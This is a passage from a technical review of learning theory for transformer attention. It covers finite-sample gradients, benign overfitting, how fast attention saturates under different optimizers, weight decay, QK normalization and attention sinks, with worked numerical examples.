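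Adding a feed-forward layer to the model allows a smaller d. Its first layer is random and frozen, with width m, and storage requires md ≳ V instead of d² ≳ V. The random layer adds another noise term, 1/(Nd√m). For V = N = 10,000 and L = 10, the conditions allow d of about 22 and m of about 460, again roughly 10,000 value parameters. At L = 100, the extra noise dominates. With m = d², the network then needs d of about 100 and a million value parameters, a hundred times as many as without the feed-forward layer. Widening the layer to m = d³ lowers d to about 40 but raises the parameter count to about 2.5 million. In the experiments, too, a wider layer reduced the required embedding dimension but increased the total number of parameters.

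### Is the cost of overlap unavoidable?

The three-step algorithm might simply be wasteful. To rule this out, Vural and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that sees only noisy versions of two statistics of each sequence, the average of its embedded tokens and their second moments. The key-query gradient at the start of training depends on the data through these statistics. By their full theorem, such a method fails unless N is at least of order V·max(1, L/d²), up to logarithms. (The informal statement in the paper's main text has a minimum where the full theorem implies a maximum.)

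They read this as confirmation that the tradeoff between data and dimension is partly statistical, but that seems too strong for the attention-only model. That model needs d² to be at least V, and L is smaller than V, so L/d² is below 1 and the bound requires only that N be at least about V. Any method needs that many examples to see every token once. The bound is stronger only when d² is smaller than L, which is possible only in the version with a feed-forward layer. Much of the requirement in the table could therefore come from the algorithm rather than the data.

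Experiments with longer training suggest the same. Vural and colleagues trained the attention-only model with Adam for 16 epochs (passes over the data), using batches of half the dataset, for a total of only 32 updates. With L proportional to V and about V·log V examples, the growth of d² with V was close to the three-step prediction after one epoch and near the storage limit by the end. More data or shorter sequences still lowered the number of parameters needed, but the exponents no longer matched the three-step prediction.

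It's harder to tell what produced the improvement, because the Adam runs also added layer normalization and so differed from the theorem's setting in optimizer, architecture and training length at once. Batches of one sixteenth of the dataset gave even better exponents, and Vural and colleagues suggest that smaller batches may increase capacity. But because the number of epochs was fixed, smaller batches also meant eight times as many updates.

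### Storage against ease of training

Orthogonal embeddings waste parameters in this task. Giving 10,000 tokens orthogonal vectors takes 10,000 dimensions, so the value matrix needs 100 million entries to store 10,000 facts. Random embeddings can store the same facts with about as many parameters as facts, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Denser storage makes the tokens overlap more, so attention needs a stronger signal to find the right one. Vural and colleagues also cite earlier research in which interference made training oscillate, and evidence that networks are harder to train when they pack many features into few dimensions.

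How much the orthogonality assumption distorts a proof therefore depends on sequence length and the amount of data. When sequences are short and there is enough data, the first gradients can overcome the noise that overlap adds, and attention selects the same token as it would with one-hot vectors. The noise can exceed the signal if sequences are long and data is limited. A proof that assumes one-hot tokens would then imply that attention selects the right token, even though the three-step algorithm isn't guaranteed to achieve this.

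Because the signal falls with the square of the sequence length, Vural and colleagues propose training at high storage density by starting with shorter or less noisy sequences, hoping that the selection rule carries over to harder ones. They compare this to how developers train language models mostly on short inputs and then extend them to long ones. Their theorem doesn't cover this kind of training schedule.

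## Population gradients, finite samples and noisy data

In their three-step proof, Vural and colleagues had to overcome both chance associations in the finite sample and overlap between embeddings. A population gradient averages out the chance associations, which removes most of the directions in which the weights could move.

### What averaging removes

Muşat and colleagues used the symmetry of their data to reduce a two-layer network to 19 numbers. Such reductions work because the population loss inherits symmetries from the data. If a rotation or sign flip preserves the data distribution, and applying it to both the inputs and the weights leaves the output unchanged, then applying it to the weights alone leaves the population loss unchanged.

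*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to a task in which one token, at a random position, determines the answer. The informative token has a mean along a hidden unit vector k⋆, while the other tokens are pure Gaussian noise. The answer is the informative token's component along a second hidden vector v⋆, plus noise. The model has two trainable unit vectors, k for finding the token and v for reading it. To make the averages computable, the paper replaces softmax with a function that acts on each token separately, so the weights can be negative and needn't add up to one.

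Any rotation that fixes k⋆ and v⋆ leaves the distribution unchanged, so the population loss depends only on the six pairwise inner products among k, v, k⋆ and v⋆. Marion and colleagues assume that one of these, k⋆·v⋆, is zero. In 400 dimensions, the loss therefore depends on the 800 trainable entries only through five numbers. Three of the five stay at zero if they start there, which leaves only k·k⋆ and v·v⋆.

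On this smaller set, the main theorem shows that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to (k⋆, v⋆) or (−k⋆, −v⋆) from almost every start. Nobody can choose such a start in practice, because the set depends on the unknown k⋆ and v⋆. Random vectors in 400 dimensions come close to it, with typical inner products of 0.05. But in simulations from random starts, the model found both vectors reliably only when the factor that multiplies the attention logits, which the theorem keeps constant, decreased during training.

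### The same average over n examples

No rotation maps a finite sample onto itself, so the terms that cancelled in the population are now merely small. To see how small, let each input contain a signal token μ + ε and a noise token ε′, where ε and ε′ have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. With v frozen, give the signal token a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Under the loss −yf, one gradient step from p = 0 moves the query vector p in the direction of

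μ + the average of (εᵢ − εᵢ′) over the n training inputs.

In the population, the average is zero and p points along μ, but in a sample each entry of the average has a standard deviation of √(2/n).

For n = 100, that is only 0.14 per entry, but in d = 1,000 dimensions the stray entries together have length √(2d/n), about 4.5. If μ has length 3, p then points 56 degrees away from μ. On a new input, the signal token gets the larger logit 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the population gradient. With n = 10,000, the two rates are almost equal.

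On the training inputs, the signal token nearly always gets the larger logit, partly because the vector p contains 1/n of each input's own noise. This component raises that input's logit gap by about 2d/n = 20, whereas the signal raises it by ‖μ‖² = 9. Attention has mostly learned to recognize the individual training inputs, so its selection rule would look nearly perfect if tested only on them.

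### A finite training set

In the example, the number of examples required to estimate a query vector with d entries grows like d. A full key-query matrix has on the order of d² entries, each estimated from n examples with an error of order 1/√n, so without further structure, keeping the total squared error bounded requires on the order of d² examples.

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, study this regime for a layer with one matrix for both keys and queries and an identity value matrix. The layer learns from the noisy outputs of a hidden attention layer. They let n and d grow together with n/d² fixed, and derive formulas for the training and test error of the best weights under weight decay. Finite data breaks the symmetry here, but the problem still reduces to six numbers, found by solving an optimization problem, because in high dimensions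 the many stray terms add up to a predictable total.

In these formulas, sampling noise spreads out the eigenvalues of the hidden matrix, much as adding a random symmetric matrix would. Weight decay then subtracts a constant from every eigenvalue and sets any that would become negative to zero. The trained matrix is therefore low-rank partly because weight decay removes directions that can't be distinguished from noise using the available data. This probably also explains the paper's finding that training the factors works better than training the entries of the product directly. With weak weight decay, the test error peaks near the largest sample size at which the layer can fit the data exactly, including the noise.

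Boncoraglio and colleagues call the result a claim and support it with a proof sketch. The result describes the global minimum of the loss rather than a training path, though simulations with Adam at d = 100 agreed with the predicted test error. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) analyses minimizers for a fixed number of heads, greater than one, in a regime with fewer samples, where the sample size grows in proportion to the dimension.

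A bound for gradient descent itself comes from Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*. In their task, a trigger word is followed by an output word somewhere in the sentence and appears again at the end. The next word is the output word with probability 1 − α and a generic word, such as "the", with probability α. No model can remove this randomness, so the best possible loss L⋆ is the entropy of the choice. For M training sentences, a vocabulary of N words and t steps of size η, normalized gradient descent reaches a population loss of at most

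L⋆ + h/(min(α, 1 − α) − √h) + (N − 1)·exp(−ηt), where h = ln(2/δ)/(2M),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.2, M = 2,048 and δ = 0.05, L⋆ is 0.500 and the middle term, the cost of finite data, is only 0.005.

Using a finite sample changes the result little because the proof leaves few quantities to estimate from data. It assumes orthonormal embeddings, replaces the softmax with linear attention and fixes the form of every weight matrix in advance. Gradient descent trains only one number, the strength of attention to words that follow the trigger. A second number comes from counting how often the generic word ends a training sentence. The theorem therefore shows that finite data barely affect the strength of a selection rule whose direction is already correct. The finite-sample results of Han and Ghoshdastidar and of Vural and colleagues are more informative about direction, because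 the attention weights there start at zero, with no built-in rule.

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang show that the direction matters. For the version without noise, they construct a data distribution on which gradient descent on the full matrix W, starting from zero, settles in a direction about 55 degrees from that of the intended matrix. This result uses the population loss, so more data would not correct the error.

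Their experiments are consistent with this. With 2,048 sentences and α of 0.2 or 0.8, models with freely trained weights did well on new sentences with familiar output words but failed when the output word had never filled that role in training. The model with the built-in form handled those words perfectly. Freely trained models failed this test even when they were trained on fresh sentences at every step. The training task had only four output words, so a model could learn to choose among those four instead of copying whatever follows the trigger. Even a larger sample from the same distribution contains no example that distinguishes the two rules.

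### Fresh mini-batches

A mini-batch gradient is noisy too, but if every batch is new, the sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel over time. With a fixed training set, the same sampling errors recur in every pass.

*Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) proves a convergence result for softmax attention trained on fresh samples. Of the L tokens in each input, R are informative, with mean θξ for a hidden unit vector ξ, and the other L − R are pure noise. Training adjusts a unit query vector q to maximize the expected squared length of the attention output, without labels or output weights. By rotational symmetry, this objective depends only on ρ = q·ξ.

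The theorem requires step sizes ηₖ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/k. The infinite sum allows q to move any distance. The finite sum of squares bounds the total variance of the gradient noise, so the random movements eventually die out. A constant step size meets only the first condition, so q would keep fluctuating. As R and L − R grow, q converges to ξ or −ξ with probability one. In 30 simulated runs, the final alignment |ρ| averaged 0.9965.

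This result is about the direction of the query and doesn't imply that attention selects the informative tokens. Since q has a fixed length, the logits can't grow as they do in the max-margin theorems. If β multiplies the logits, then at q = ξ the noise tokens together receive a share of

1/(1 + exp(βθ)·R/(L − R)).

With 500 informative tokens, 10,000 noise tokens and βθ = 1, the noise tokens receive 88% of the attention. Truong found almost perfect alignment with these token counts, and notes that attention shifts away from the noise tokens only if informative tokens vastly outnumber them.

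The other possible limit, −ξ, is worse, because informative tokens then get lower logits than noise tokens. The proof's lemma that the objective always increases with ρ would make −ξ unstable, but the lemma seems too strong. With very many tokens in a fixed dimension, the objective approaches w²θ² + 2wβθρ + β², where w is the attention on informative tokens. If informative tokens are rare and βθ exceeds 1, this expression falls as ρ rises from −1, so a run that starts near −ξ can stay there. Few runs should be affected, because a random start in high dimension has ρ near zero, where the objective increases with ρ.

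For single-location regression, the evidence on mini-batches is experimental. Marion and colleagues trained with fresh batches of five examples in 80 dimensions, and both trained vectors still converged to the hidden ones from random initializations. They leave a theorem for finite data and stochastic training to future work.

### When attention fits wrong labels

A network shows benign overfitting if it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new data well. Flipping a tenth of the labels in the earlier example shows how attention can begin to do this. Each mislabelled input pushes p away from its own signal token, which reduces the signal's contribution to the logit gap from 9 to 7.2. For a mislabelled training input, its own noise also contributes −20, so attention moves off the signal token. On new inputs, the signal token still gets the larger logit 84%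 of the time.

Moving attention away from the signal token isn't enough to fit the wrong label, since the noise token has a score of zero. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) therefore adds weakly relevant tokens. Each input has one relevant token that carries the signal μ of its true class. A few others carry a signal ρ times as strong, for a small ρ, and one of these, the confusing token, points to the wrong class. The remaining tokens carry no signal, and every token includes Gaussian noise of variance σ². A small fraction of the training labels is wrong. The output vector v stays frozen at an informative value, so any memorization must happen in W and the query vector p, which are both trained by gradient descent from small random weights.

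The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), and the number of training examples n. Sakamoto and Sato prove two cases:

- If SNR² is much larger than 1/n, there is a time at which attention fits only the correctly labelled examples. On the mislabelled ones it selects the relevant token and so gives the true class.
- If SNR² is much smaller than 1/n, there is a time at which attention fits all the labels. On mislabelled examples it first moves away from the relevant token and then towards the confusing one.

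In both cases the error on new data is small. As in the example, the threshold depends on how ‖μ‖² compares with σ²d/n, up to constants. The second case also requires SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4). Sakamoto and Sato argue that when SNR² is below order d^(−1/2), noise dominates selection and overfitting becomes harmful. They leave open what happens between these two levels.

They also ran one simulation for each outcome, with 20 examples of eight tokens, a fifth of the labels wrong and ρ = 0.1:

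| | Harmful overfitting | Benign overfitting | No overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Signal length ‖μ‖ | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| n·SNR² | 0.1 | 4 | 200 |
| Training accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Test accuracy | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Token selected on mislabelled examples | Confusing token or a noise token | Confusing token | Relevant token |

In the harmful run, the confusing token's signal has length 0.5, which is less than the typical noise in that direction, so a pure noise token can fit the wrong label just as well as the confusing token.

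The benign run has n·SNR² = 4, but the theorem requires this product to be much smaller than 1. Together with the theorem's lower limit on the signal, this condition requires the dimension d to be much larger than n⁴, which is 160,000 for 20 examples. The simulation used 2,000 dimensions, so it supports the predicted behaviour outside the range the proof covers.

Even when overfitting is benign, a model can take very long to generalize. The logit that attention gives to the class signal grows like n·SNR² times the logarithm of training time, so the time needed to generalize contains the factor exp(1/(n·SNR²)). This factor is about 55 when n·SNR² is 0.25 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Fitting the training labels doesn't take this long, so a run stopped soon after it reaches perfect training accuracy may still do badly on new data.

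The softmax makes the proof harder than the corresponding proofs for linear classifiers, because an example's influence depends on how far its attention has saturated. If an example places attention a on the relevant token, its weight in the gradient includes the factor a(1 − a). Suppose nine correctly labelled examples have a = 0.99 and one mislabelled example has a = 0.5. The nine then have a combined weight of about 0.09, while the mislabelled one has a weight of 0.25. A small share of wrong labels can therefore dominate an update late in training, so the proof has to track these weights throughout.

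In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) found benign overfitting after only two gradient steps. They train the output vector along with the query and assume that signal and noise tokens are perpendicular. They also study max-margin solutions that fit every label, and prove that a sufficiently large signal-to-noise ratio is both necessary and sufficient for benign overfitting. This is compatible with the second case of Sakamoto and Sato, which requires a small ratio, because they also ask when gradient descent fits the wrong labels at all. The max-margin solutions fit all labels by construction, so they need only enough signal to generalize.

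The product n·SNR² appears again in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies training on deliberately perturbed inputs. Its result that overfitting is benign requires this product to be at least a constant and the perturbation to be small compared with the signal. Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the optimizer. Li and colleagues found harmful overfitting under sign descent.

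### Good test accuracy without a clean selection rule

Test accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. If the relevant token has a score of 1 and the confusing token a score of −0.1, the output has the right sign when the relevant token gets more than 1/11 of the attention (about 9%), even if the confusing token gets all the rest. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate while most of its attention is on the wrong token. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem bounds the error on new inputs, but this alone doesn't show that attention on those inputs is concentrated.

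When benign overfitting occurs, attention does not follow a single selection rule on the training set. It selects the relevant token in correctly labelled inputs and the confusing token in mislabelled ones. Nothing in the inputs shows which labels are wrong, so the weights W and p can produce this difference only by memorising the noise in individual examples. Without overfitting, attention selects the relevant token in every training input, but training accuracy is lower.

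Sakamoto and Sato also tested pretrained image and language models, retraining only the final attention layer with 10% of the labels wrong. On handwritten digits, training loss stayed near zero while test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000, which looks like benign overfitting. On news topics, training loss was zero throughout but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%, which they interpret as harmful overfitting. These results cover only loss and accuracy, so they don't show whether attention moved to confusing tokens on the mislabelled examples, as it did in the simulation.

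## Convergence in direction and saturation in finite time

The max-margin theorem describes a limit that training reaches only at infinite norm, but every real run stops after finitely many steps. By then, attention may be almost entirely on one token while the direction of the weights is still some way from its limit.

### Time to saturation with two tokens

Take one input with two tokens, a frozen v and the loss −yf. Let z be the logit gap between the better token and the other one, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the attention on the better token. (In this section p is an attention weight, not the query vector.) If the unit of time absorbs the vector lengths and the score difference, gradient flow gives

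dz/dt = p(1 − p).

Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(z) + exp(−z), the time needed to go from a gap of zero to a gap of z is

t = 2z + 2 sinh z.

Reaching p = 0.9 takes 13 units of time, 0.99 takes 108, and 0.999 takes 1,013. For large z the exponential dominates, so the gap grows like log t, and training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to it. The weight on the other token falls like 1/t.

A step-size rule that compensates for the shrinking gradient removes most of this delay. If the gap kept growing at its initial speed of 0.25, p would reach 0.999 after 28 units of time. Normalized gradient descent keeps the gap growing at a constant speed, and sign updates have a similar effect. Polyak's rule uses the step size (L − L⋆)/(2‖∇L‖²), where L⋆ is the lowest possible loss. With two tokens, each Polyak step adds 1/(2p) to the gap, so p passes 0.999 after 13 steps. The rule requires L⋆, which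 is easy to calculate when v is frozen but is rarely known for a full network.

### Rates with several inputs

Vasudeva and colleagues proved convergence rates for normalized gradient descent on W with v frozen, under the conditions described earlier (equal scores for the non-optimal tokens, small initialization and nearly orthogonal tokens). Nearly orthogonal here means that each token's squared length must be at least 4nTΥ times its inner product with any non-optimal token of another input, where n is the number of inputs, T is the number of tokens in each, and Υ depends on the scores. With 100 inputs of ten tokens and the same scores in every input, this factor is more than 4,000. Random vectors are typically that close to orthogonal only in more than 16 million dimensions.

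Under these conditions, the norm of W grows in proportion to the number of steps t. The cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin direction is at least 1 − C/t^(3/4), and the attention on each optimal token is eventually at least

1/(1 + (T − 1)·exp(−ηt/(8B²Λ²))),

where η is the length of a step, B the length of the longest token and Λ the norm of the max-margin solution.

Vasudeva and colleagues also state the rate t^(−3/4) for the distance between the two unit matrices. But that distance is √(2(1 − cosine)), so the bound on the cosine gives only t^(−3/8). Halving the guaranteed distance therefore takes about six times as many steps, whereas halving the guaranteed weight on the other tokens takes a fixed number of extra steps. (These are guarantees, and actual convergence can be faster.)

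The paper also covers joint training of v and W from zero, for inputs of two Gaussian tokens in which the optimal token is longer. The proof uses normalized steps for W that shrink like 1/t, so the norm of W grows only like log t. The loss falls at least as fast as exp(−ct^(1/3)) for some constant c, while the bound on the direction of W improves only like 1/log t, down to a tolerance ε. For t = 1,000,000, t^(1/3) is 100 but 1/log t is still about 0.07. The result for v is also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests, because the theorem guarantees only about a quarter of the maximum margin, not convergence to the max-margin direction.

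In the paper's synthetic experiments with v frozen, normalized steps were much faster than plain gradient descent, and Polyak steps were faster still. The implementation caps the Polyak step size, so that rule later turns into plain gradient descent and slows down. Both rules also beat stochastic gradient descent in fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on two text datasets. But normalized steps were slower on image datasets, so the two-token calculation doesn't predict which rule will train a whole network faster.

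### Saturation before alignment

The earlier example with inputs A and B shows how far apart saturation and alignment can be. A's keys are (1, 0) and (0, 0), B's are (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the max-margin direction for the trained query vector is (1, 0.5). Gradient flow from zero gives:

| Time | A's attention on the worse token | B's attention on the worse token | Angle to the max-margin direction |
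|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 6% | 23.5° |
| 216 | 1% | 0.2% | 6.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 5.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.00005% | 2.4° |

The query vector takes about 10¹⁴ units of time to come within one degree of its limiting direction. The angle shrinks like 1/log t because the difference between the two logit gaps approaches a constant, log 4, which becomes small relative to the gaps as they grow. Normalized gradient flow follows the same curve at constant speed, so the query vector comes within one degree after moving a distance of about 36, or roughly 360 steps of length 0.1. Attention still saturates well before the direction settles.

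Vasudeva and colleagues establish these events in the opposite order, first showing that W aligns with the max-margin direction and then deducing that attention saturates. Their proof therefore guarantees saturation only from a time that may be much later than when it first occurs.

The remaining angle can change which token gets the most attention on a new input. Suppose the new input has two tokens whose keys differ by (1, −1.75). At time 216, when attention on both training inputs is at least 99% correct, the query vector gives about two thirds of the attention to the second token. The first gets more than half only after about time 33,000.

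Interpreting where a head attends on a given set of inputs, for instance that it attends to the previous token in ordinary text, requires only saturation on those inputs, which one can check directly from the attention weights. Interpreting W itself, or using the max-margin solution to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, requires W to have converged in direction. Near-one-hot attention on the training data is weak evidence of that convergence, because W saturates attention in any direction that separates the chosen tokens once its norm is large enough.

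### What stops the logits from growing

Theorists treat saturation as a success, but engineers often try to prevent it. *MERIT* (2025) describes large-batch training of GPT models with AdamW in which the largest attention logit rises sharply, attention collapses to one token, and training becomes unstable. Several things can stop the logits from growing, and each leads training to a different endpoint.

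Weight decay on W at rate λ changes the two-token equation to dz/dt = p(1 − p) − λz. The gap z then levels off at 3.3 for λ = 0.01, with 96.5% of the attention on the better token, and at 5.2 for λ = 0.001, with 99.5%. If the gap is instead the product of one key weight and one query weight of equal size, and each decays at rate λ, growth stops when p(1 − p) = λ. For λ = 0.01, this leaves 99.0% of the attention on the better token. Because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, any λ above 0.25 drives both weights to zero and attention to uniform.

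Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay substantially lowers the rank of the key-query product, even when every training example is new, and that such low rank can hurt language models. The size of the reduction depends on the strength of the weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved this rank, while the default setting left it nearly full.

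The limit is then a finite minimizer of the loss plus the penalty, instead of having infinite norm. This minimizer also minimizes the loss under some bound on the norm, so by the earlier result of Tarzanagh and colleagues, its direction approaches the max-margin direction only as that bound grows. For inputs A and B, the best query vector is 6 degrees from that direction at length 5 and 0.7 degrees at length 50.

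**Early stopping.** An early-stopped run ends at a point on the training path, which Tarzanagh and colleagues approximate by treating the norm bound as a proxy for the number of steps. The approximation is reasonable in the example. At time 216 the query vector has length 5.5 and is 6.8 degrees from the limit direction, while the best vector of that length is 5.5 degrees from it.

Slow saturation doesn't seem to take up most of a language model's training. *S³* (2026) measured attention entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads, in checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1.4B on a fixed set of texts. Average entropy fell during about the first 2% of training steps and then stayed level. In the two-token equation, the remaining 50-fold increase in time would add 3.9 to the logit gap. The level average suggests that something else limits the logits, though a falling learning rate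 or heads that move in opposite directions could also help explain it.

A single head can become less selective during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked one head in a model with 160 million parameters. Its attention on its target token was 0.9% at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, 69% at step 5,000 and 93% at the end of training. In a model with 410 million parameters, the corresponding attention fell from 72% at step 3,000 to 34% at the end. The two-token equation can't produce this decline because its frozen v keeps the target fixed.

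Query-key normalization rescales each query and key to length √h, where h is the head dimension, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that all tokens share. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 are among the models that use it, according to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). With every gain at 1 and the usual division by √h, no logit can exceed √h, which is 11.3 for h = 128. A token with this maximum logit gets 98.8% of the attention if 999 other tokens have logits of zero, but only 45% if 99,999 do. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite a general proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention can't stay sharp as the context grows if the spread of the logits is bounded.

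Training then optimizes the angles between queries and keys while the gains set their lengths, so the endpoint is finite as long as the gains are. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the growth of a normalized model's largest logit slowed and then levelled off. The paper attributes the remaining growth to the gains.

Normalization also removes variation in key length, which trained models use. When Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between texts in a 190-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.188 without normalization and by only 0.00012 with it. Yet from 760 million to 7 billion parameters, models with and without normalization differed by at most 0.01 in training and validation loss, so language models of these sizes apparently don't need unbounded logits to predict well.

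A related method, QK-Clip, scales down the weights of a head when its largest logit exceeds a threshold such as 100. This controls extreme logits but barely limits saturation, because a logit gap of 10 between two tokens already leaves the lower-scoring one with less than 0.005% of the attention.

The loss can be lowest when attention is spread over several tokens. Suppose "good the" has label +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, and v is frozen so that "good" contributes 2 to the prediction and "the" contributes 0. The logistic loss is lowest at f = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the attention on "good" converges to 69% and the gap between the two scores converges to 0.81. Most next words in natural text are similarly uncertain, although a trainable v could shrink instead of attention spreading out. When the best output averages several tokens, the gaps among those tokens converge while their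 lead over the rest keeps growing. The norm still diverges, but attention approaches a fixed mixture.

### How many heads are close to one-hot

The entropy of attention weights aⱼ is −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ. It is zero when one token gets all the attention and log n when n tokens share it equally. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines a language model whose mean attention entropy before pruning is 2.0 nats, equivalent to an even split over about seven tokens. The first token gets 42% of the attention.

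Sharp heads exist but seem to be rare. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorts the 100 heads of a model that reuses its layers and labels two as sharp (entropy below 1 nat), three as previous-token heads and two as current-token heads. The other 93 are broad or general, so at most 7% are below 1 nat. Even a head below that threshold can split its attention evenly between two tokens. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds one head with extreme selectivity for the previous token in each of three small language models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) lists three heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stays below 0.06 on all 11 of its tasks, though it counts 0.5 as high, so its scale may differ. Qwen3 normalizes its queries and keys, so this normalization evidently doesn't rule out sharp heads.

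*From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much more extreme saturation in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some heads have an entropy below 10⁻⁵ throughout an input, though a head can be this sharp on one text but not on another. With two tokens, an entropy this low requires a logit gap above 14, which the two-token equation would take about 1.5 million units of time to reach. But Xu and colleagues measured a compressed version of attention that summarizes each block of tokens by its largest and smallest coordinates. This probably exaggerates the logits, so the 10⁻⁵ threshold is weak evidence about attention between individual tokens.

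The most complete survey is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), which classified the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. It excluded attention sinks, tokens such as the first one that attract attention without supplying useful content, and assigned the remaining attention to twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current word. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's main operation accounted for 23% of its attention outside the sinks. These figures measure how consistently a head follows one rule, so a head that selects a single token each time but switches between rules also counts as diffuse.

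Sinks account for much of the concentration that does occur. They received 60% of all attention in Oskin's census, and a quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for more than a fifth of the queries. Barbero and colleagues report strong first-token sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, but by default they require an average weight of only 0.3, far from one-hot. Sinks can also produce very large logits. *MUON-RT* (2026) reports a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the 26 to 28 heads with logits above 100 were all sink heads.

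The value vector of a sink can be very small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the network. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. In max-margin terms, a sink has a token score near zero, so it is the optimal token whenever every other token would hurt the prediction. Saturation on a sink is therefore compatible with the max-margin theorems, but it shows only that the head is inactive on that input.

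## Gradient descent, sign descent and Adam

In the two-token equation, attention saturates slowly because gradient descent steps shrink with the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's step, which removes most of this slowdown but also changes the direction in which the weights grow.

### Adam's update

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of its square:

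m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√s

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m covers roughly the last 10 steps and s the last 1,000. (Implementations also correct both averages for starting at zero, and add a stability constant of about 10⁻⁸ to the denominator.)

If a weight's gradient changes little from step to step, m is close to g and √s is close to |g|, so the weight moves by about η, however small the gradient is. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, the step is exactly η and Adam becomes sign descent, w ← w − η·sign(g), as Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*. Experiments also support the approximation. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Kunstner and colleagues (2023) in which Adam beat gradient descent on transformers even without mini-batch noise, and sign descent performed nearly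 as well as Adam.

The approximation is poor for a weight whose gradient is mostly sampling noise. √s is then about the standard deviation of the noise, so the average step, η times the mean gradient divided by that standard deviation, can be far smaller than η.

### Steps to saturation

If the trained weight is the logit gap between two tokens, starting at zero, and the step size is 0.01, sign descent increases the gap by 0.01 at every step. The better token gets 99% of the attention at a gap of 4.6 and 99.9% at a gap of 6.9.

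| Training rule | Steps to 99% | Steps to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about 10,800 | about 101,000 |
| Adam, common settings | roughly 1,200 | roughly 3,900 |
| Sign descent | about 460 | about 690 |

Gradient descent could use a larger step size, so the ratio between the two columns is more informative than the absolute numbers. Reaching 99.9% takes gradient descent more than nine times as many steps as reaching 99%, but takes sign descent only 1.5 times as many.

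Adam falls between gradient descent and sign descent because s still includes older, larger gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, √s can shrink by at most 0.05% per step. If the gradient shrinks faster than that, Adam's steps get smaller, so the gap can't keep growing by more than about 0.0005 per step. This growth is still linear, so in the long run it is far faster than the logarithmic growth under gradient descent.

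Separate key and query weights make sign descent faster still. If the gap is a product kq and both factors start at 0.01, each factor grows linearly with the number of steps, so the gap grows quadratically. Attention passes 99% after about 210 steps and 99.9% after about 260.

### Margins in different norms

Gradient descent and sign descent each move in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given step size. Gradient descent measures step size by Euclidean length, while sign descent uses the max-norm, the largest absolute entry of the step, and so moves every entry by the full amount allowed.

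Suppose the only training input has two tokens, and the better token's key minus the other's is (1, 0.5). Training starts from p = (0, 0). The gradient always points along this difference, so each rule moves p in a fixed direction from the first step. That direction gives the largest margin in the rule's own norm. The table includes two versions of mirror descent, which the next subsection explains. Its last column shows one token's score minus another's on a new input, where the first token's key minus the second's is (−0.6, 1) and p is rescaled so that p₁ = 1.

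| Training rule | Direction of p | Lead of the first token on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, exponent 1.1 | (1, 0.001) | −0.60 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.5) | −0.10 |
| Mirror descent, exponent 3 | (1, 0.71) | 0.11 |
| Sign descent, or Adam without the stability constant | (1, 1) | 0.40 |

All four select the same token in training, but they disagree about the new input, and longer training won't make them agree.

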